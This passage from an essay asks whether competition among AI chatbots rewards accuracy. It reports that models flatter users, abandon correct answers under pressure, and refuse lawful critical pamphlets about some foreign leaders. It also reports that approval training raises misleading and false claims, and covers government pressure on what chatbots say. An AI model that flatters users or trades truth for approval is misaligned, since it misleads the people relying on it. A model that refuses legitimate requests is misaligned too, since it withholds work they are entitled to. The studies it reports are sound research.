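Some direct evidence comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored the slant of comments by counting partisan phrases, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro did with newspapers. It found that language models polarized people's positions while softening the emotion. The softer emotion is half of what the optimists predict, and it may be the more important half for people who mainly worry about hatred between the parties. But Reddit commenters are an unusual group. In this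 sample, those with no clear slant made up 59.4 percent of commenters but wrote only 17.9 percent of the comments, so the results may not apply to someone who privately asks a chatbot about a ballot measure.

Even if competing AI systems did converge on expert opinion, they would repeat the experts' mistakes. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium was responsible, and most specialists did not believe them. Chatbots trained on the medical writing of 1983 would have told patients that stress was to blame, and a patient who consulted three of them would have received the same answer from each.

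## Whether users choose the more accurate system

On many questions, one AI system is more accurate than another. The marketplace-of-ideas argument then depends on users preferring the more accurate one, because Holmes's test of an idea was whether people came to accept it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People's reactions to actual conversations give less support to the idea that they prefer accurate systems.

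### How users rate systems that agree with them

Sycophancy includes dropping a correct answer when the user objects, praising a weak poem because the user wrote it, and telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Researchers measure different behaviors, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out, so the rates they report may not be comparable.

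Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, approved of users' conduct 49 percent more often than people did. For part of the study, they chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

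In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some got a version instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the rest got one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People told they were right became more convinced of it and less willing to apologize. They also rated the quality of the responses about 9 percent higher and their willingness to use the system again 13 percent higher.

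Participants often described the approving version as "objective," "fair" or "honest." An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people who talked to the approving version mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the disapproving one. That suggests many didn't notice the flattery. But nobody in the experiment talked to a neutral version, so the ratings show only that people prefer approval to condemnation. They may not prefer approval to an evenhanded answer.

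Naveed and Fain's experiment comes closer to testing accuracy. They compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They left one at its default behavior, instructed another to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and instructed the other two to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right on 82 percent of questions, the default on 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic version on 9 percent. The default version also sided with users' stated opinions 72 to 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would indicate that the opinions had no influence.

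Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction on average, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the default. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful. They may value accuracy but enjoy agreement more, like the newspaper readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

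These results don't quite show users choosing the less accurate system, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and questions about a four-day workweek have no correct answer. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. A developer that released the accuracy-first version would still see its satisfaction scores fall.

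More encouragingly, the two deliberately sycophantic versions earned no higher ratings than the default. If that holds more widely, developers who seek users' approval have no reason to make their systems more flattering, though they also have little reason to change the default, which already flatters users and is well liked.

Some users notice when a system flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that about 1.3 percent of the discussions described a loss of trust, because praise from a system that praises everything is worthless. Other users knew that ChatGPT was validating them and welcomed it. One person credited the validation with improving someone's mental health. Users who welcome validation won't switch to a more critical system when they learn that one exists.

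### Training for approval

Users' ratings also affect what systems say later, because developers train on them. In "Moloch's Bargain," El and Zou tested what happens when models learn purely from an audience's approval. (The title alludes to an essay about competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value.)

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, and were instructed to stay faithful to the facts they received. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by another language model each picked a favorite. One method trained the model to write more like the version most readers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

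Both methods made the models slightly more popular. In head-to-head comparisons with their untrained versions, the trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be a tie. The table shows the percentage of messages that another model flagged for each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
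| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
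| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most rates rose, but from low levels. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's social media posts. On the same task, Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, even though its posts became more popular.

The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the 6.3 percent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

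The study defined "disinformation" as any number missing from the source material, which included true statistics from elsewhere but not false claims without numbers. It defined "populism" as charged phrases such as "take back," which need not be false. The sales examples are clearer; after training, for instance, one pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

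El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined only by traits such as age and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56 percent, so its pitches appealed to humans as well as to simulated readers. This doesn't show that people preferred false pitches, because the trained model misrepresented the product in only 2.6 percent of cases.

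The experiment supports the limited conclusion that training on approval does nothing to discourage falsehoods the audience can't detect, and sometimes encourages them. How often it encourages them depends on the model, the task and the audience.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, found a similar trade-off with human audiences. The methods that made language models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Post-training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener mattered less.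 Persuasive models worked mainly by giving people a lot of information.

In this study, the methods that changed more minds produced less accurate claims. False claims may not persuade better than true ones, since a model that states facts as fast as it can may run out of accurate ones. But the study comes close to a direct trial of Holmes's test, and acceptance was a poor guide to truth. No opponent challenged the claims, as one would in an AI debate.

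### Why wrong answers go unnoticed

Questions about voting rules should be an easy case for the marketplace-of-ideas argument, because they have correct answers, voters have a reason to care about those answers, and officials publish them online. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on how seven AI products answered such questions before the November midterms.

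Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's reporting on AI answers about how to vote. In October, 13.9 percent of these answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go to vote on the wrong day. A nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study that produced these figures. The study covered 151,872 answers in all, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

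Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

On these figures, a voter who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have cut the chance of a wrong answer by about two-thirds, so there was a difference in accuracy for competition to reward. But voters had little way of knowing which system was more accurate. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and a voter who didn't already know the dates would have seen nothing wrong.

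Other tests also found serious errors, though the rates depend on what each test counted. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29 percent of answers to general voting questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 percent as potentially misleading to voters. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90 percent of chatbots' answers about elections failed. That study also failed answers for bias or poor sources, so its figure does not measure factual errors alone.

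Many voters use a chatbot to avoid the work of checking an official website. One man who had used a chatbot to research candidates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he didn't have time for the kind of research he used to do. Others would use the chatbot itself to check facts. Anchor Change, a newsletter, reported that 43 percent gave this as a use in a June 2026 poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so.

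Following a chatbot's links may not help either, as the Ballot Brief suggests. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports other errors in the guides that *The Washington Post* collected. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from the cited websites, so a voter who clicked on the link would have found the same mistake there.

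Chatbots can still be better than what people used before. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher whose students did that well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic." This result is a good reason to use a chatbot, but it doesn't help users choose the most accurate one.

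The reward for accuracy can be weak when few users check the answers they get. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 people who can't judge the answer for themselves. The first gives 100 wrong answers and the second gives 200. If one person in 20 checks, 5 people catch the first system in an error and 10 catch the second. Even if all of them leave, the second system loses only 5 more users than the first. If the second system is also more agreeable, and this persuades an extra 1 percent of its users to stay, it keeps 10 more users and ends up with more than the first.

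### Comparing and switching

Users could overcome some of this by asking several systems the same question, but it is hard to say how many do. Companies' published user totals don't show this, because one person may appear in several of them, and someone with three chatbots may use one at work, one for pictures and one because it came with the phone.

Comparing answers with a friend is an imperfect way to judge which system is more accurate. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research at MIT on how chatbots answer questions about elections, and reports that two people may get different answers. The researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If one person gets a good answer from Gemini and another gets a bad one from ChatGPT, the difference may come from the users as well as the systems.

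Personalization also discourages users from switching systems. A system that has stored someone's job, allergies and half-finished novel can give that person more useful answers than a rival without that information. The rival may be more accurate about tax law, but the user notices having to explain everything again. Stucke points out that Meta wants to tailor its assistant to each user's interests, personality and "how they think about the world." He expects this to reinforce people's biases. If he is right, a system's memory would make it more likely to agree with the user, as well as more convenient.

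Many people never choose a system. Gemini comes with many Android phones, and Copilot comes with Windows. An office worker may use Copilot because the employer already pays for Microsoft's software, a reason unrelated to Copilot's accuracy. Asking a second chatbot is often free, but a person who sees nothing wrong with the first answer has no reason to take the extra minute.

People try rival systems when they see a benefit. Stucke notes that Gemini overtook ChatGPT in 2025 as the top free app in Apple's App Store. Google had just released an image editor that became very popular. Users can judge edited images for themselves, as they can computer code, so competition in image editing works much as its supporters describe.

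### Advertising, subscriptions and business customers

Stucke attributes the problem only partly to users' habits. Companies that sell advertising also earn more when people pay attention for longer, so they collect data about each user, learn what keeps that person engaged and supply more of it. If division and falsehood hold attention better than careful reporting, a new competitor will supply them too. Stucke therefore argues that another TikTok would not restore the marketplace of ideas.

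His evidence comes mostly from social media. A study of nearly 126,000 news stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 found that users were 70 percent more likely to share false stories than true ones. In another experiment, a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of the 742 participants for six weeks. Those users spent about 9 percent less time a day on Facebook and a little more on other sites, such as Reddit. A platform that hid toxic posts might therefore lose users to one that didn't.

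These studies support the argument unevenly. The Twitter study measured falsehood, but the browser experiment measured toxicity, and a toxic post can be accurate. Stucke also cites research on 51,680 political videos on TikTok, in which partisan videos drew about twice as much engagement as nonpartisan ones, but toxic videos drew only 2.3 percent more interactions than others. None of the studies involved a chatbot. Posts in a feed compete for brief attention, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to appeal a parking fine wants an answer and may leave once they have it.

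Advertising could still distort chatbots' answers. If a free system earns money from each minute of use, its developer gains by making it pleasant to talk to and prolonging conversations, and sycophancy helps with both. Advertisers might also want answers that favor them. Before their company sold advertising, Google's founders warned that advertising-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers." OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

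Subscriptions give a developer less reason than advertising does to hold people's attention. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they use the system for one hour or fifty, and the fifty hours cost the developer more in computing. But the developer needs subscribers to renew, and they renew a product they like. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to return to the version that took their side. A developer that depends on renewals therefore has almost as much reason to please its users as one that depends on advertising.

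Business customers differ from ordinary users because the person who chooses the system is often not the person who receives its flattering answers, and a large buyer can test several systems before paying for one. Kotran's argument that professional standards protect ordinary users depends on buyers like these.

Whether an employer has reason to choose the more accurate system depends on the task. Naveed and Fain ran a second study in which 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. The drafts improved in every group, and their final quality did not differ significantly between groups. An employer judging systems by the quality of routine emails would have found no reason to prefer the accuracy-first version. Sycophancy can do more damage in technical work. Naveed and Fain cite a study in which it kept beginners from correcting their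 misconceptions. An employer who tests systems on such work would have a reason to reject the flattering one.

### Tests, embarrassment and retreat

Most users don't have to compare systems themselves if a few experts do it for them. Researchers publish benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and developers advertise high scores on them. This helps competition reward accuracy, but only the kinds that the benchmarks measure. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, Naveed and Fain's four versions all scored between 53 and 54.4 percent. A buyer with only those scores would have thought the versions were equally reliable, although one changed nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

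Public criticism can also lead developers to improve a product. ChatGPT relied less on the Ballot Brief after the *Post* asked about it. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company also added official information about registration, deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT in October 2026 through Democracy Works, which collects it with help from election officials. Such changes can help everyone who asks, including people who never heard of the criticism. But Schaul and Duncan found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships for election information had not prevented significant errors.

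The clearest retreat from sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Users had posted examples of the updated model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI later said that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off.

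Competition for approval helped cause this failure, and public embarrassment led OpenAI to correct it, but only because the flattery was so extreme that people shared it as a joke. Milder flattery attracts less attention. The default model that sided with users' opinions 72 to 80 percent of the time in Naveed and Fain's tests was also from OpenAI, which released it well after this correction.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users complained that the new model felt cold and asked for the old one back, though they may have missed its warmth or familiar style more than its flattery. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, at first only for paying users.

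## Government pressure on what AI systems say

Governments, like the users who missed GPT-4o, want AI systems to answer differently, and they have ways to apply pressure beyond complaining. They buy AI systems, enforce consumer-protection law and investigate companies, and some censor AI output.

Holmes wrote his dissent for defendants who faced long prison terms. The American measures on AI answers are much milder than that. The Trump administration defends them as a remedy for political slant that developers hide from their users. Critics reply that the measures let officials decide which answers count as true.

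### What the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires that the large language models federal agencies buy be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and that their developers not tilt the answers toward an ideology. The ideas the order singles out all come from the left, including "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism."

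One of the order's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tuned Gemini to show a variety of people but had not accounted for requests where variety would be inaccurate. The case supports the administration's worry, because the developer's own aim made the output less accurate in a way users had not requested. But public ridicule led Google to suspend Gemini's generation of images of people within days.

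A developer that wants to sell to an agency mostly has to supply documents. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to ask for the developer's acceptable-use rules, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, help for users and a way to report bad answers. The order also lets a developer disclose its ideological judgments instead of removing them, which it can do by revealing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first question.

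*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) reproduces a standard contract clause that the government proposed in June 2026. Under the clause, a model would have to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory," and the contractor could not "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments." Under the 2025 order, if a developer breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the developer for removing the system.

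A government has good reason to care about political slant in the software its staff use. Few people would want a benefits office to answer questions with a chatbot that promoted either party. Three advocacy groups that oppose the administration's wider policy on AI slant concede that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026).

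The effect on the public depends on how developers comply. A system prompt written for one agency doesn't change the chatbot the public uses. But if a developer changes a model's post-training to satisfy the government and sells the same model to the public, the government's preferences also shape the answers the public gets. In the order, Trump said the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. A year later, his administration proposed to regulate some of this through consumer-protection law.

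### The FTC's argument

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, mainly targeted state AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, to explain how that ban applies when a state requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs." The FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to publish a proposed policy statement, which it announced on July 1.

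Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the reasoning. Companies that market AI systems as tools for solving problems have promised, openly or by implication, the best answers they can reasonably produce. People believe these promises, and more than 90 percent of the time they accept an answer without checking it. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers answers toward another objective without telling users is probably deceiving them.

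The FTC's main example of deception is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer regards as historical injustices. The motive doesn't matter, whether it is strong political views, fear of a public outcry or a desire to comply with a state law. Honest errors, such as a model inventing a court case because of a technical weakness, don't count as deception.

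The commission also accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy, brevity and clarity, or may ask it for something deliberately untrue to entertain them, according to a passage Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *A view from DC*. A company can change what users expect by prominently disclosing its objectives, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what people would assume. Steptoe notes that the FTC offers little guidance on what wording would be enough.

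Colorado was the FTC's main example of a state that pushes developers to distort what their AI systems say. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law that xAI had challenged with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. The FTC objects to the new law too, because a developer can be liable for discriminatory results and might quietly make its system less accurate to avoid liability. The commission argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

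But both Colorado laws concern important decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and neither governs how a chatbot discusses immigration. The FTC's theory reaches much further than the law that prompted it. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the theory could affect companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

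The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, and there was no report by early December that the commission had adopted it. The law firm ZwillGen points out that even a final version would not have the force of law. It would, however, indicate to companies which cases the FTC might bring, and an investigation can be expensive even for a company that would win in court.

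### Who decides what is accurate?

In 2004 the liberal group MoveOn complained to the FTC about a very similar promise, Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced," which it said deceived viewers. Szóka and colleagues at the think tank TechFreedom recall that the commission's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act because he could not evaluate the slogan without evaluating the news. The *Encyclopedia Americana* made an even bolder promise in 1922, when it advertised itself as accurate, fair and free of every kind of prejudice. The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices but has never policed the objectivity of their articles.

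Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC may punish a specific, testable claim about a product. In 1967 the FTC acted against a publisher whose advertisements promised that a book would enable readers to prevent most diseases. A company that advertised a chatbot as correct about drug doses 99 percent of the time would be making such a claim. xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" is much harder to prove false. Sayyed (2026) adds that the FTC has inferred a single industry-wide promise from different companies' marketing.

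The evidence about users is also thin. The figure of more than 90 percent comes from an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7 percent of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. That count would probably miss someone who closed the chat and looked at an official website. People who don't check may be busy or indifferent, as Szóka and colleagues point out, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they expect neutrality.

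TechFreedom's alternative has a similar weakness. Szóka and colleagues argue that consumers can easily ask several AI systems the same question and judge the slant of each. They can, but the midterm election tests suggest that someone who needs an answer will find it hard to recognize a bad one.

Public Knowledge and its two co-signers make the more basic objection that no untouched, neutral model exists for the FTC to protect. Nobody can turn a pretrained model into a useful chatbot without choosing which answers are better. For example, two draft answers on the minimum wage might both be factually correct, but one begins with the average finding of many studies and the other with the disagreement among economists. Raters steer the model by preferring either one.

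The FTC could reply that it doesn't need a neutral model to recognize a lie. If a developer secretly instructed its chatbot to deny that a famine had happened, the commission could check the answer against the historical record, and the raters' rankings of essays on the minimum wage would be irrelevant. This reply is fair for extreme cases, but most disputes about chatbots are over contested questions like the minimum wage, and the FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw."

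Officials can also be wrong about facts. The three groups point out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim." A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. A chatbot that follows this evidence contradicts a federal agency. The FTC has not threatened anyone over vaccines, but a future commission of either party could apply the same theory to vaccines or climate science.

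In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) reject the assumption that correcting for discrimination makes a system less accurate. Their advocacy group, Free Press, argues that biased data are themselves a major cause of error. A hiring tool that learns from a company's past decisions may predict whom the company used to hire rather than who would do the job well. If the company overlooked qualified women for decades, a correction can make the tool's predictions more accurate. In other cases, correcting for equal results may reduce accuracy, which would give the FTC's concern some basis. Only testing a particular tool can show whether a correction makes it more or less accurate.

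The proposal is even less suited to addressing the political slant that researchers have measured. A rule against suppressing accuracy would not obviously apply to the one-sided answer on the death penalty, for example. To reach such answers, the FTC would have to treat unbalanced answers as inaccurate and then decide which arguments a fair answer includes. Muris refused that task, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody* that it was not the government's job.

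### What disclosure could do

The FTC's proposal would let developers sell chatbots with any opinion, including socialist or Christian ones, as long as customers know what they are getting. Elliot (2026) defends the proposal in *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left*, arguing that users have a right to know a model's agenda.

The argument for mandatory disclosure is a good one by the standards of the marketplace theory itself. Users can't leave a system because of its slant if they don't know about it, and an individual user sees too few answers to notice a mild one. A developer knows what instructions it wrote and what it told its raters to reward. If it had to reveal them, competition might begin to reward balance where it currently can't. The government would supply information to buyers, as it does when it requires food companies to list ingredients.

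The FTC wants companies to disclose when their systems put some objective ahead of what users want. This is a problem for a developer that thinks its treatment of race is more accurate than its rivals', because it would have to describe that treatment as less accurate. Courts let the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about products, but both TechFreedom and the three groups argue that an admission of bias is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

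Public Knowledge and its co-signers prefer disclosures that don't require anyone to agree about bias. A developer could publish its system prompt, list its sources of training data and fill in a standard sheet of technical facts. The prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't require the developer to take a side. The signers think political and other benchmarks are not yet reliable enough for a legal requirement. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

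Publishing system prompts can give outsiders specific instructions to criticize, as it did with Grok. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. When Grok praised Hitler that July and called itself "MechaHitler," outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed that instruction.

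A published system prompt would not reveal a slant that came from pretraining or from raters' preferences. Hardly any users would read the prompt, but journalists, researchers and rival companies would, and they could tell everyone else. Publication would still help the market work without asking the FTC to decide whether an answer is true.

### Missouri's letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices and demanded all their documents about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a curated answer. Developers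 choose and weight material throughout training, so the demand could cover almost everything they had written about how they build a model.

Bailey called the ranking of presidents a straightforward historical question with a factual answer. He could point to actions by Trump that a fair answer should mention, such as moving the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, even when it draws on facts, and opinions about political leaders are what Holmes most clearly meant to protect.

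Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York official could not use her power over insurance companies to punish the NRA for its speech. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that a state likewise can't use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how a chatbot ranks Trump. Bailey had earlier opposed government pressure of this kind when he helped lead Missouri's suit against the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts.

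A legal right offers little protection if companies don't use it. Evelyn Douek of Stanford said that companies may prefer to appease officials, and that such letters can succeed by turning up embarrassing internal messages. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. A company that needs data center permits, export licenses and federal contracts has more to lose by defying an attorney general than a pamphleteer did.

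### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic defied the government over how the military could use its model, not over what the model says. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defense work, including other contractors' work.

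Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2-1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

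The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army can't safely depend on a supplier that might restrict or alter a tool during an operation, and no company has a right to a defense contract. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company without giving Anthropic a label that affects its other customers. The appeals court's reasoning would also apply to nearly every developer, since nearly all of them can influence their models, so officials could choose which companies to call risky.

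That choice matters for chatbots' answers even though the case is about weapons. A developer that has watched Anthropic's experience may decide not to risk a dispute with the government, its largest potential customer, over a frank answer about the president. It could change the answer without any official having mentioned it, and users would never learn why.

### Is the market failing?

The administration's supporters think that developers are already using their power over public opinion and that somebody has to limit it. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* describes an earlier test in which Gemini, asked to evaluate all 100 senators, named several Republicans but no Democrats as violating its hate speech policy. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, reports critically on a December 1, 2026, speech in which Vice President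 JD Vance accused the people who build AI of pushing their politics into its answers.

The complaint about political bias is not only partisan, since the public did perceive most models as leaning left, and competition among developers has not removed that lean. A few unelected companies can change what millions of people read by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. Republicans also think that Democrats began the government pressure. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. On this view, the FTC is protecting users from the politics of developers, and is also protecting developers from having Colorado's politics imposed on them.

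Public Knowledge and its co-signers agree that concentration in the AI industry is a real concern, and they want the FTC to address it by enforcing competition law. But they object to officials who claim to be removing bias while disfavoring one side's ideas. Conservatives would likewise not see an order as neutral if it listed Christian nationalism and climate denial as dogmas that models must avoid.

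They also doubt that the administration would enforce its rules evenly. Grok's 2025 episodes seem to fit the FTC's theory better than most of the commission's own examples, all but one of which were hypothetical, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026). Yet the three groups know of no FTC action against xAI over these episodes, and Bailey did not write to xAI either. They add that the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million shortly after the "MechaHitler" episode. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic won contracts with the same ceiling at about the same time, which weakens the groups' point about the contract.

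A measure helps the market if it gives users or their advisers facts they can use to choose, and if an official can enforce it without deciding which answer is right. Publishing system prompts passes that test. Bailey's letters fail it, since he complained that the chatbots had reached the wrong conclusion about Trump. The FTC's proposal passes only in part, because it relies on disclosure but would require the FTC to judge an answer's accuracy before deciding that a company had something to disclose. The FTC may also extend this approach beyond chatbots. Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* notes that in February 2026 the FTC warned Apple that the choice of stories in its news app might deceive users.

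### Censorship that crosses borders

China sets official requirements for what chatbots say. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert the state. A developer whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under the tests in a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden ones. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

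These rules do not bind American developers who serve users elsewhere, but their systems show some of the same reluctance. The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Meta Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board put seven kinds of request to ten commercial models, in English, as a user in Australia. For example, it asked them to write critical pamphlets and limericks and to give reasons for joining a protest.

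The models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in countries that permit it, such as Chile, Japan and the United States, than in countries that punish it, such as Cambodia, China and Turkey. Anthropic's Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China. Someone in Brisbane would have had trouble getting help with a leaflet for a protest against the Saudi government, even though the leaflet would have been legal in Australia.

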